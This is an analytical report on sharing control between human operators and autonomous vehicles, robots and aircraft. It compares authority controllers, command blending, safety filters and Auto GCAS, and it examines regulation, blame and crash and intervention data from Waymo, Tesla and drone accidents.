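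Systems also differ in who may change the division of work during a mission. Tessier and Dehais distinguish adjustable autonomy, where only the operator can change it, from adaptive autonomy, where only the agent can. Adjustable autonomy lets an operator take over from an agent that seems to be wrong, but a slow or mistaken operator then makes performance worse. Adaptive autonomy reacts faster, but the operator can't take over unless the agent initiates the change. Under mixed initiative, either can make the change. They think this is probably the best approach, but it makes disagreement more likely. They point out that one earlier system could detect inconsistent decisions by people and agents, but its designers never specified who should have priority.

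### Replanning before taking control

Mercier and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an authority controller, a part of the robot's software that detects conflicts over resources and looks for a way out. It tries the least drastic solution first:

1. It looks for a new plan that keeps everyone's goals and existing rights. Sending the operator a message can be part of this plan.
2. If no such plan exists, it changes who has authority over one or more resources and searches again.
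3. If that fails too, it drops one or more goals.

In the steering example, the operator moved the joystick while the robot was driving to a waypoint. The operator has the right to preempt the steering, so the robot can't simply take it back. In *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais give a simple solution that needs only the first step. The robot lets the operator steer and resumes its journey when the operator releases the joystick. This preserves both goals, but the robot arrives later.

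Suppose the operator then drives too close to an obstacle. Driving requires a safe distance, which is now lost, so the controller urgently returns the steering to the robot. This requires the second step, in which the controller gives the robot the right to preempt the steering and then removes that right from the operator. An emergency task moves the robot clear. Unlike ordinary driving, this task can start without a safe distance, because its purpose is to restore one.

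In the longer French account, the robot's use of the steering is temporary but its gain in authority is not, although Mercier and colleagues call that gain temporary. Once the distance is safe again, the robot releases the steering and the operator can drive, but the controller does not restore the earlier rights. The robot can now take the steering from the operator at any time, and the operator can no longer take it back. One careless approach to a wall could therefore leave the operator unable to intervene for the rest of the mission. A rule that returns the right to the operator, perhaps after a minute of safe driving, would fix this.

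In this example, a distance threshold determines when the operator is overruled, so the decision is really made by whoever chose the threshold before the mission. That person couldn't know why an operator might want to get close. In the battery experiment, participants had to drive within 1.5 metres of the target to read it. A robot with a safety distance of two metres would have kept pulling away before they could do so.

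Mercier and colleagues call the criteria that justify giving an agent more or less authority "meta-authority", and they left these criteria to future work. They also hadn't tested whether the robot could take over from an operator who stops responding. In their second battery experiment, the formal plan had the robot preempt the steering, but participants could still go on driving. The experiment therefore showed that a message could usually persuade them to let go, but not what happens when a robot takes control by force.

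### Averaging the two commands

Blending avoids having to choose a winner. The usual formula is

command = a × human + (1 − a) × machine

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the operator has full control, and if a is 0, the machine does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats switching control from one to the other as a special case of blending.

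*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a working shared-control system. An operator drives a robot with a joypad while obstacle-avoidance software calculates its own speed and direction. The robot follows the average of the two commands, each weighted at 0.5, a value the researchers chose by rule of thumb.

Averaging the two commands works well if they are similar. If the operator steers 20 degrees left around a tree and the software steers 14 degrees left, the robot turns 17 degrees left and passes the tree. Averaging also reduces the effect of small errors in either command.

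But if the operator steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 20 degrees right, the average is zero and the robot drives straight into the tree. Changing the weight helps little unless one party gets nearly all the control, and then the commands are barely blended. For example, if the robot needs to turn at least 12 degrees to clear the trunk, it will hit the tree at any value of a between 0.2 and 0.8.

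The same failure occurs whenever two choices are safe but the ones between them aren't. Suppose a truck is approaching a junction, and a car can safely cross ahead of it at 30 km/h or wait. If the operator commands 30 and the software commands zero, averaging the commands sends the car into the junction at 15 km/h, which is too slow to cross safely.

One way around this is to blend probabilities instead of steering angles. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* points out that a robot limited to fixed directions may have no command between "up" and "right", and adds randomness so that a blend always exists. At the tree, the robot would have a 50% chance of going left, a 50% chance of going right and no chance of going straight. It would have to stick to its first choice, because a robot that chose again every half second could swerve back and forth and hit the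 trunk. An operator would also find it hard to work with a vehicle that picks a side at random.

A better solution is for the software to keep more than one option open. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) criticises linear blending for limiting the machine to a single best decision, which is averaged with the operator's. If the software kept both routes around the tree as options, it could go left with the operator. The paper replaces the average with a joint probability model of the operator, the machine and the people moving around them. The model favours safe, efficient actions that operator and machine can agree on. The paper proves that linear blending is a special case of this model.

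*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) applies this kind of model to two driving problems. In the first, a distracted driver looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. Plain blending partly follows the driver's command, which is dangerous. The joint model has no safe route into oncoming traffic to combine with that command, so the car ignores the command.

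Blending could get the same result with a collision guard that rejects unsafe human commands. But in the second problem, merging into heavy traffic, the guard keeps the car from moving. The software can't find a route that meets its safety threshold, so it overrides the driver every time. Removing the guard lets the car move but makes the startled driver dangerous again. These are illustrations chosen by the method's proponents, so they are better evidence of what is wrong with blending than of how well the alternative would work on a real road.

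### Safety filters

A safety filter gives the operator more freedom than blending does. It passes the operator's command unchanged if it would keep the vehicle within a safe set, a set of states the designers consider acceptable. If the command would take the vehicle outside the set, the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps it inside.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

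rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its margin. A vehicle with plenty of margin can approach the edge quickly, but one at the edge can't go any farther. As *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, meeting such a condition is enough to keep a system that starts in the safe set from leaving it. Among the allowed commands, an optimiser picks the one that differs least from the operator's.

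Suppose a robot must stay one metre from a wall, so h is its distance to the wall minus one metre. With k at 0.5 per second, this is what happens when the operator drives straight at the wall and holds the joystick at 1.5 metres per second:

| Distance to the wall | Fastest approach allowed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s, as ordered |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
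| 1 m | 0 m/s | Stops approaching |

The operator can still reverse or drive along the wall at any point. The filter intervenes earlier and takes much less control than the authority controller, which took over the steering completely, but only after the operator had breached the safe distance.

A filter also resolves the original disagreement at the tree. The operator's command of 20 degrees left is safe, so the filter passes it through, even though the vehicle would have steered right. But if the operator steers straight at the trunk, the nearest safe headings, 12 degrees left and 12 degrees right, are equally close to the command, and a slight tremor of the joystick could send the vehicle back and forth between them. The designers need a rule for breaking such ties and keeping to the chosen side.

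The 2026 BarrierIK framework combines both methods by blending the user's command with the machine's and then filtering the result. In the tree example, the filter would stop the robot from following the averaged command into the trunk, but the same tie would then arise in the filter.

The operator sometimes has to tell the filter what not to avoid. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot whose filter detects obstacles with an onboard depth camera. The robot can't throw a switch if its software keeps its hand away from the switch, so the operator selects a target and the filter excludes that object from its constraints. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the safety decision to the operator, and selecting the wrong object would remove the protection where the hand is about to go.

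Filters have two more serious weaknesses. They enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down, and they have to recognise when those limits apply. In the Austin school bus case, a filter that only prevented collisions would probably have let the car go, because nobody was in its path. The filter would also have needed to include the law on school buses and to recognise the bus's signals, which the car had asked about.

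Filters also make errors, because they can misjudge when they need to step in. Here the machine checks the person, so the earlier arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. An operator might give 10,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous commands and wrongly changes 0.2% of the safe ones leaves 5 errors and adds about 20, which halves the total. If a better operator gives only 10 dangerous commands, the same filter leaves 1 and adds about 20, which roughly doubles the total. The filter may still be worth having, because most of its errors will slow the vehicle needlessly, while the operator's might be collisions.

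### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

Crewed aircraft provide the best precedent for letting a machine overrule a person. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up.

The system compares the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up, and acts when there is almost no room left between the two. Suppose a jet is 1,000 metres above the ground, descending at 150 metres per second, and needs 400 metres to recover. The pilot has four seconds to pull up before the software has to. Air Combat Command describes it as a design requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

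The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. Some F-16s carry two people, which would explain why more pilots than aircraft were saved.

Calling something a save is partly a judgment, since somebody has to conclude that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. The judgment is easy in some cases, such as the one Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. A trainee lost consciousness under heavy acceleration in an F-16 and survived because Auto GCAS flew the recovery. Neither a warning nor a rule that the pilot's command always prevails could have helped him.

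The laboratory also states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is a claim about what the system can do, made by an organisation promoting its own technology. A fair assessment would also need the number of times the system pulled up when it shouldn't have, which neither developer includes in its count of saves.

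Still, a dozen saves are strong evidence that a narrow machine veto can work, and the reasons are fairly clear. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software rarely has to infer the pilot's intentions. Because hills don't move, the system can store a map of them. The right response is nearly always to pull up. The system also waits until the last moment, when most attentive pilots have already acted, which keeps false overrides rare.

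City streets meet few of these conditions. Pedestrians move and aren't on the map, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. Drones avoiding other aircraft are an intermediate case, so ACAS Xu gives the remote pilot early guidance before issuing a direct instruction. The precedent is closest for a drone flying near terrain, because a remote pilot who has lost the link can't control the aircraft, just as an unconscious pilot on board couldn't.

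The pilot also has final authority over Auto GCAS, which has an override function, according to Defence Blog. The pilot normally flies, but the software can take over for a few seconds, and a conscious pilot can cancel the takeover. This arrangement provides a backup when the pilot is unable to act, and still lets the pilot overrule the software if it is wrong.

### Planning around the operator's state

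Auto GCAS works without checking whether its pilot is awake. Some researchers want vehicles to estimate their operators' condition and assign tasks accordingly, so that authority shifts between operator and vehicle before anything dangerous happens.

Such a planner can't observe attention directly, so it estimates the probability that the operator is distracted and updates it. Suppose the probability starts at 20% and the operator doesn't respond to an alert. If distracted operators miss 90% of alerts and attentive ones miss 10%, the probability rises to about 69%. The planner then compares the expected delay from each option. If taking over from an attentive operator wastes two minutes and leaving a distracted one in charge wastes three, taking over is better whenever the probability is above 40%, so the missed alert changes the decision.

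Caroline Chanel, Nicolas Drougard, Frédéric Dehais and Raphaëlle Roy studied a version of this problem in *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (2020). Participants worked with a robot to put out fires while dealing with other hazards. Missions in which they drove the robot by hand were randomly mixed with missions in which it drove itself. The researchers recorded participants' heart activity, eye movements and on-screen actions.

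Automation seemed to help in low-scoring missions and hurt in high-scoring ones. Software that used all the measurements could predict whether a new participant's mission would score high or low with about 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result supports the idea that the best division of work depends on the person. But a planner that misjudges operators could lose much of the benefit. Suppose strong operators put out 30 fires by hand, weak ones put out 10, and the robot alone puts out 20 regardless of the operator. If half the operators are strong, then always driving by hand and always using the robot both average 20 fires. Perfect allocation would average 25. A planner that is right three-quarters of the time would average 22.5, losing half the possible gain even before counting the time and confusion that each handover causes. The experiment didn't test live switching,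 so it couldn't measure those effects.

Mercier and colleagues object more generally that planners of this type need a value for every outcome, and they regard those values as subjective. In the example above, the 40% threshold came entirely from the values of two and three minutes. If the delay from a distracted operator were six minutes, the threshold would fall to 25%. They object similarly to assigning tasks by past success rates, because an average covers very different situations. An operator who usually drives better than the robot may drive worse when there is glare on the screen.

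### Advice that a vehicle may refuse

Remote assistance reverses the usual problem because the vehicle keeps control and must decide whether to follow a person's advice. The ability to refuse is of little use when, as in Austin, the vehicle has requested help with something it can't check for itself. Refusing good advice can also do harm by leaving the vehicle stuck, perhaps blocking a fire engine.

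German law addresses whose command prevails more explicitly than most. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have technical supervision, a person who can approve its manoeuvres and deactivate it. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down van, it must bring itself to a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone.

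Either party can block any command from the other that it considers dangerous. This seems a good arrangement for a vehicle that can wait safely, but two cautious parties will keep the vehicle stopped more often than one would.

### California's rules for remote staff

California revised its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026. The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, who can revise a vehicle's goals or alert it that it needs to stop, but can't drive it.

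California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed both definitions to match SAE's standard after the industry objected to earlier drafts. The department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirements for remote staff from test vehicles to commercial ones.

The qualifications reflect the difference in control. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a fairly clean record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. An assistant needs a valid licence and training for each type of request. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that foreign licences count, so companies can keep using assistants overseas.

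Both kinds of worker must be able to immobilise the vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there with its self-driving functions off. An assistant may only be able to advise the vehicle to go, but an order to stop is binding. This is sensible because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong decision to move, though there are exceptions, such as when an assistant stops a car on a level crossing.

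Police and emergency crews have authority over both the operator and the vehicle. During a traffic stop, remote staff may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area. Companies must now have someone who is aware of the vehicle's situation answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds.

### Final authority and blame

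American drone law gives the human pilot much more authority. Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, with final authority over it, and requires that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. This rule copies the traditional one for the captain of a crewed aircraft.

The main argument for such a rule is accountability. If a drone injures someone, the victim and the courts need a person who had the power to prevent it and can explain why they didn't. Software can't be ashamed, lose its licence or go to prison. A pilot who expects to answer for the result also has a good reason to be careful. Having one clear final authority makes it less likely that everybody assumes somebody else is in charge.

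The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish replied in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can put the blame on someone who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash is an obvious but imperfect example. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had removed most of the other safeguards. She had the least power to change that, and she was the only person a court punished.

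California's new testing rules could produce a similar result. They require a test driver to obey every traffic law "whether the vehicle is in autonomous mode or conventional mode", except when safety requires otherwise. This gives the driver a reason to pay attention. It also makes the driver responsible when the software runs a red light, even if the driver had only half a second to intervene.

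For cars with no driver, the state holds the company responsible. A police officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. But according to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV would do with it. The department has other powers, including reducing a company's fleet or its hours of operation.

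Accountability is a good reason to give a person real authority, but not authority in name only. Operators should answer for a decision to the extent that they had the information to judge it, enough time to act and a command that the vehicle would obey. The Austin assistant seems to have had the time and the authority, but Waymo, as much as the assistant, should answer whether the picture on the screen was good enough to show the bus's signals.

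## What accident and intervention records show

Tesla has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, when a remote operator drives one of its robotaxis into a fence, but nobody has to report a crash that an operator prevents. Accident records therefore contain many of the operators' mistakes and almost none of their successes.

A remote takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report, so crash reports can't show how often takeovers end in a collision. This is why every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*.

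Tesla has reported five crashes under remote driving, but judging the operators fairly also requires the total number of takeovers. Five crashes would be an alarming 1% of 500 takeovers, but 0.01% of 50,000. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that Tesla doesn't disclose the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

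A fair estimate also requires an account of what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. A takeover that ends safely may have prevented a collision, or it may have made no difference. Accident files don't contain the lists needed to estimate d and f in the earlier formula. Estimating d requires a list of the agent's errors, including those the operator missed, and estimating f requires a list of the agent's correct decisions, including those the operator overrode without causing harm.

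### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel. For each time a safety driver took over, the researchers, who all worked for Waymo, used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the software had kept driving.

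They took the version of the software that had been running in the real car, gave it the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. Then they checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

An overlap in the simulation didn't always mean there would have been a crash. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The simulated Waymo slows down, but the car behind continues at full speed, as it did in the recording, and runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues replaced the recorded movement with a model of how a person brakes or swerves, and counted a contact only if the two still touched.

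In the simulation, 29 takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not, so there must have been over 29,000 takeovers. Only a tiny fraction of them were for safety reasons. Counting each takeover as a prevented crash would overestimate the safety drivers' value about a thousandfold.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulation predicted another 27 if the safety drivers hadn't taken over. On this estimate, safety drivers prevented 57% of contacts. They also made two of the real contacts less severe. Schwall and colleagues classify those two by their simulated outcome, which is why their totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated:

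| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Safety drivers prevented or softened nearly all of the crossing and turning collisions but hardly any of the rear-end ones. A safety driver can brake for a truck that ignores a stop sign, but in almost every rear-end collision another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was waiting at a junction, and the safety driver could do little about that.

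Most of the contacts were minor. Schwall and colleagues expected no injuries in 30 of the 47, and no severe or life-threatening injuries in any. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Three of those happened and five were simulated, so the safety drivers seem to have prevented some of the worst contacts too. In all eight, another driver had broken a traffic rule or made some other mistake.

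One of the five involved a car travelling the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't react. That's reasonable, but if the driver had swerved, there might have been no crash for the takeover to prevent. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers might have prevented a real collision even though the simulation showed no contact.

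This is the best evidence here that a person can catch a driving system's failures in time. The study reports no contact caused by a takeover, though it wasn't designed to count unnecessary takeovers that did no harm, such as needless braking. But Waymo was assessing its own cars with its own simulator. It also chose safety drivers with good driving records, trained them, imposed strict rules on phones and continually monitored them for drowsiness. The driver in the Tempe crash had much the same job with far less supervision, so the results don't apply to safety drivers in general.

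They also describe software from 2019, and better software leaves a safety driver fewer collisions to prevent.

#### Comparing cars with and without a safety driver

A simpler approach is to compare contact rates with and without a safety driver. Waymo's cars had 19 actual contacts in 6.1 million supervised miles, or about three per million. They also drove 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel and were in one collision, in which another car hit a Waymo from behind. That is 15 per million miles, but one crash is far too little data to establish a rate. Waymo also openly extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that crash, which inflates the rate.

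The next figures cover more miles but are hardly easier to interpret. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 contacts, nine of which caused no damage, and no injuries were reported. The contact rate was about six times the rate in the supervised miles and over twice the rate the simulation predicted for cars without safety drivers.

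Safety drivers should not be credited with the whole difference, because the software and the locations had also changed. The supervised miles were all in the Phoenix area, while the million driverless miles included some in parts of California. A fair comparison would need cars running the same software on the same streets, with and without a safety driver, but a company that doubts its software would be wrong to run that experiment on public roads.

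Simulation avoids this problem because it can compare what happens to the same car in the same situation with and without human intervention. But it works best for safety drivers, whose takeovers change what happens in the next few seconds. Schwall and colleagues point out that it is difficult to predict how other road users will behave over long periods. A remote assistant's answer can affect where a car goes for several minutes, and by then the simulated traffic might look nothing like the real traffic.

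### Five crashes under remote driving

Tesla's crash reports give the most detailed public record of remote drivers' mistakes:

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
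| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without.

A safety monitor was aboard in the first two remote-driving crashes, so each car had two people in the loop. Both times, the monitor requested help, and the remote operator took control and crashed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, while TechSpot describes Tesla's monitors as sitting in the front passenger seat. If TechSpot is right, the monitor had the best view of the fence but no steering wheel or brake pedal.

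The monitor in the fence crash had minor injuries but didn't go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. The operator was in no danger. The three crashes after January damaged only property.

Transmission delay may have contributed to the two fastest crashes. At 9 mph, a car travels about seven metres in the 1.8 seconds that the earlier example allowed for delay and reaction. At 0.4 mph, it travels about 30 centimetres. The Dallas car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, so even 30 centimetres might have been too far. But it seems at least as likely that the operator, relying on a camera feed, misjudged a gap that someone at the scene could have got out to check.

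In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over, according to Motorhead. It's unclear from the other report why the operator was driving. Most of these takeovers therefore weren't false overrides in the strict sense, because the software had no working plan to replace. Each takeover was less safe than leaving the car where it was, but somebody has to move a stuck car eventually, so the better comparison is with sending someone to drive it out in person. That is slower but might have avoided most of these crashes.

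#### Missing and misleading entries

Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the written description in every robotaxi crash report, so the first two remote-driving crashes became public only months after they happened. Motorhead reports that two of the five reports don't list a remote operator in the field for who was driving, and all five list Tesla's driving system as engaged. A researcher who used only the standard fields would have blamed the software for two crashes that people caused.

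Motorhead also compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, which have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. None of these reports describes a remote operator driving the car. This supports the companies' claim that their staff don't drive, but it doesn't show that remote assistance is safer. If a remote assistant gives bad advice and the car then hits something, the software was still driving, so an accurate report could leave out the assistant.

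#### Are remote drivers worse than the software?

Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. If nobody was aboard those three cars, remote operators were driving in an eighth of the 24 crashes without a monitor. They presumably drove much less than an eighth of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is probably far higher than the software's.

That still wouldn't show that they drive worse than the software, because they mostly take over where the software has failed to find a way forward. The three recent crashes took place on a dead-end road, in a narrow gap, and in an alley with a utility pole on one side and a dumpster on the other. The software might have done just as badly driving out of those places.

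A similar problem can make safety monitors look harmful. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate of one Tesla robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes, all with monitors aboard, in about 800,000 miles. Motorhead reports that cars without monitors had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September, which gives about one crash every 83,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures show that the cars crashed less often after the monitors left.

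But Electrek points out that Tesla hadn't yet used higher-speed routes without a monitor in the car. If the monitored cars drove the harder routes, they would crash more often however well the monitors did their job. The software also changed between the two periods.

The mileage is uncertain too. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* cites a Tesla figure of 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October. That is hard to reconcile with nearly two million at the end of September, unless Tesla's fleet suddenly began driving far more. Tesla also claimed that nobody had been injured in those miles, but Motorhead counts a driverless crash that sent someone to hospital.

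### School buses in Austin

Some dangerous mistakes don't appear in crash statistics. A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals, and the car passed the bus without hitting anyone. The NTSB could reconstruct the event from video. The bus had outside cameras, including some on its stop arms to record drivers who fail to stop. If the assistant had made a similar mistake about a delivery van, there might be no public record of it.

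The January 12 case followed a series of similar violations. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025. Waymo blamed a software problem that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. The school district counted five more cases in November, after an earlier software update had failed to fix the problem. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem.

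The recall was another software update. In the January 12 case, about a month later, the mistaken answer came from a person.

Comparing 19 software errors with one human error doesn't show which was the bigger danger, because neither error rate is known. The software's rate depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, and the assistants' rate depends on how many times the cars asked about one. The assistants were a valuable check if they got one answer wrong in 1,000, but not if they got one wrong in three. According to Fortune (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 6.34 million miles in Austin by September 2025, but that figure can't substitute for either count because most of those miles presumably had no school bus in sight.

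It is also unclear which errors came from software and which from people. Waymo said only that a software issue had contributed to the earlier passings, not whether an assistant was involved in any of them. Two days after the January 12 case, another Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't mention whether that car sent a request for assistance.

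If the recalled car had received its update, the January 12 case fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the operator makes a growing share of the remaining errors as the agent improves. One case can't establish a trend, but it shows that fixing how the software responds to a school bus isn't enough if an assistant can still tell the car that no bus is there.

### Human error in drone accidents

Investigators of drone accidents often report the share that involved human error. A high share doesn't show that removing the operator would prevent most accidents.

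The share depends on how often everything else fails. Suppose a military drone has 100 accidents in a certain number of flight hours, and engineers then make its engine and electronics much more reliable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents from equipment failure | 80 | 20 |
| Accidents from operator error | 20 | 20 |
| Share from operator error | 20% | 50% |

The operators are exactly as good as they were before, and the drone is much safer. Only the share has got worse.

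The share of accidents attributed to human error also leaves out flights that operators saved. Suppose operators cause 60 of 100 accidents but prevent another 200. Removing them would eliminate the 60 but allow the 200, raising the total to 240. If they prevent only 10, removing them would cut the total to 50. The human-error share is 60% in both cases, so an air force can't use it to determine whether removing operators would reduce accidents.

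Removing the operator wouldn't necessarily prevent even the 60 accidents, because something else would have to do the operator's work. Software that chooses where to land will sometimes choose badly. In 2014, a Watchkeeper wrongly registered a landing and pitched into the ground without any mistake by a pilot.

Many accidents also have more than one cause. An investigator could reasonably attribute the Nogales crash to human error (the skipped checklist), equipment failure (the locked console) or bad design (the lever that changed function). The same applies to the Watchkeeper WK050 accident, in which the pilot cut the engine after the aircraft's computer failed to detect that it had landed.

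"Human error" may also include mistakes by mechanics, commanders and designers, and removing the pilot would not prevent a mechanic from fitting a part badly. A list of what each operator did wrong is therefore more useful than the overall percentage of accidents attributed to human error. If many pilots make the same mistake at the same console, replacing the console may be cheaper and safer than replacing the pilots.

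### Driverless cars and human drivers

Robotaxis now drive enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Fortune reports that over 127 million autonomous miles, Waymo's fleet reduced crashes that caused injuries by 80% and those that caused serious injuries by 91%. The size of these reductions depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

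By contrast, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes an analysis from a transport research programme at Hunter College in New York. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes involving serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and that its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area was over three times that of the New York drivers.

Both findings could be arithmetically correct. New York's for-hire drivers are professionals who work in a city where heavy traffic often keeps speeds low. A robotaxi could be safer than the average driver in Phoenix and still have more serious crashes per mile than a taxi driver in Manhattan. Comparing a robotaxi with people who drive on the same streets is a better test of whether it makes those streets safer. Serious crashes are also rare, so a few more or fewer can change the rate considerably.

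#### Choosing the human baseline

Crash-rate comparisons depend as much on which crashes are counted as on which drivers are compared. TechSpot cites NHTSA data showing that Americans average one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, which is almost nine times as often as people by the first measure and about three and a half times as often by the second.

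Even the second may be too harsh. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reports Electrek's finding that the median speed before the crash in Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports was 1 mph. People rarely call the police after a minor scrape at that speed. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police, and that estimate doesn't include contacts that cause no damage.

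The same problem affects Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles. *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a comment on the 2020 study, estimates that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 events over that distance, about 12 of them reported to the police. Waymo's total of 47 is ordinary by the first estimate but about four times the second. The comment praises Waymo mainly because other people were in some way at fault in every event. That favours the software, although a careful driver also avoids some crashes that would have been somebody else's fault.

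Crashes that injure someone are better for comparison because people are more likely to report them and because they come closer to measuring what matters. But comparing them requires many more miles of driving. Schwall and colleagues warned that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes, so the much longer record since then is valuable.

#### Where the remote operator disappears

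The 80% reduction, if exactly right, would show that Waymo's whole system (software, sensors, maps, company rules and remote assistants) causes fewer injuries than continuous human driving. The comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the assistants, or whether they reduce it.

For example, a driverless fleet might have 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Without its human assistants, the fleet might have had 25, which would mean they helped, or 18, which would mean they did harm. The public could not tell which, because it would see only the 20 crashes that happened.

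The assistants probably have little effect on this number, because most collisions happen too quickly for them to take part. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said its car had already slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. Crash rates therefore mostly measure the software's driving. Remote assistants have more influence over whether a stopped car should start moving again, how long it blocks a street and whether it obeys school bus laws. A fleet could have a low injury rate even if its assistants made the Austin mistake every week.

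Switching the assistants off to see what happens would be a bad experiment. The San Francisco blackout came close to being one, because many cars waited a long time for answers. It mainly showed how slow help affects traffic and emergency crews when the traffic lights have also failed, and it gave little information about what the assistants contribute on a normal day.

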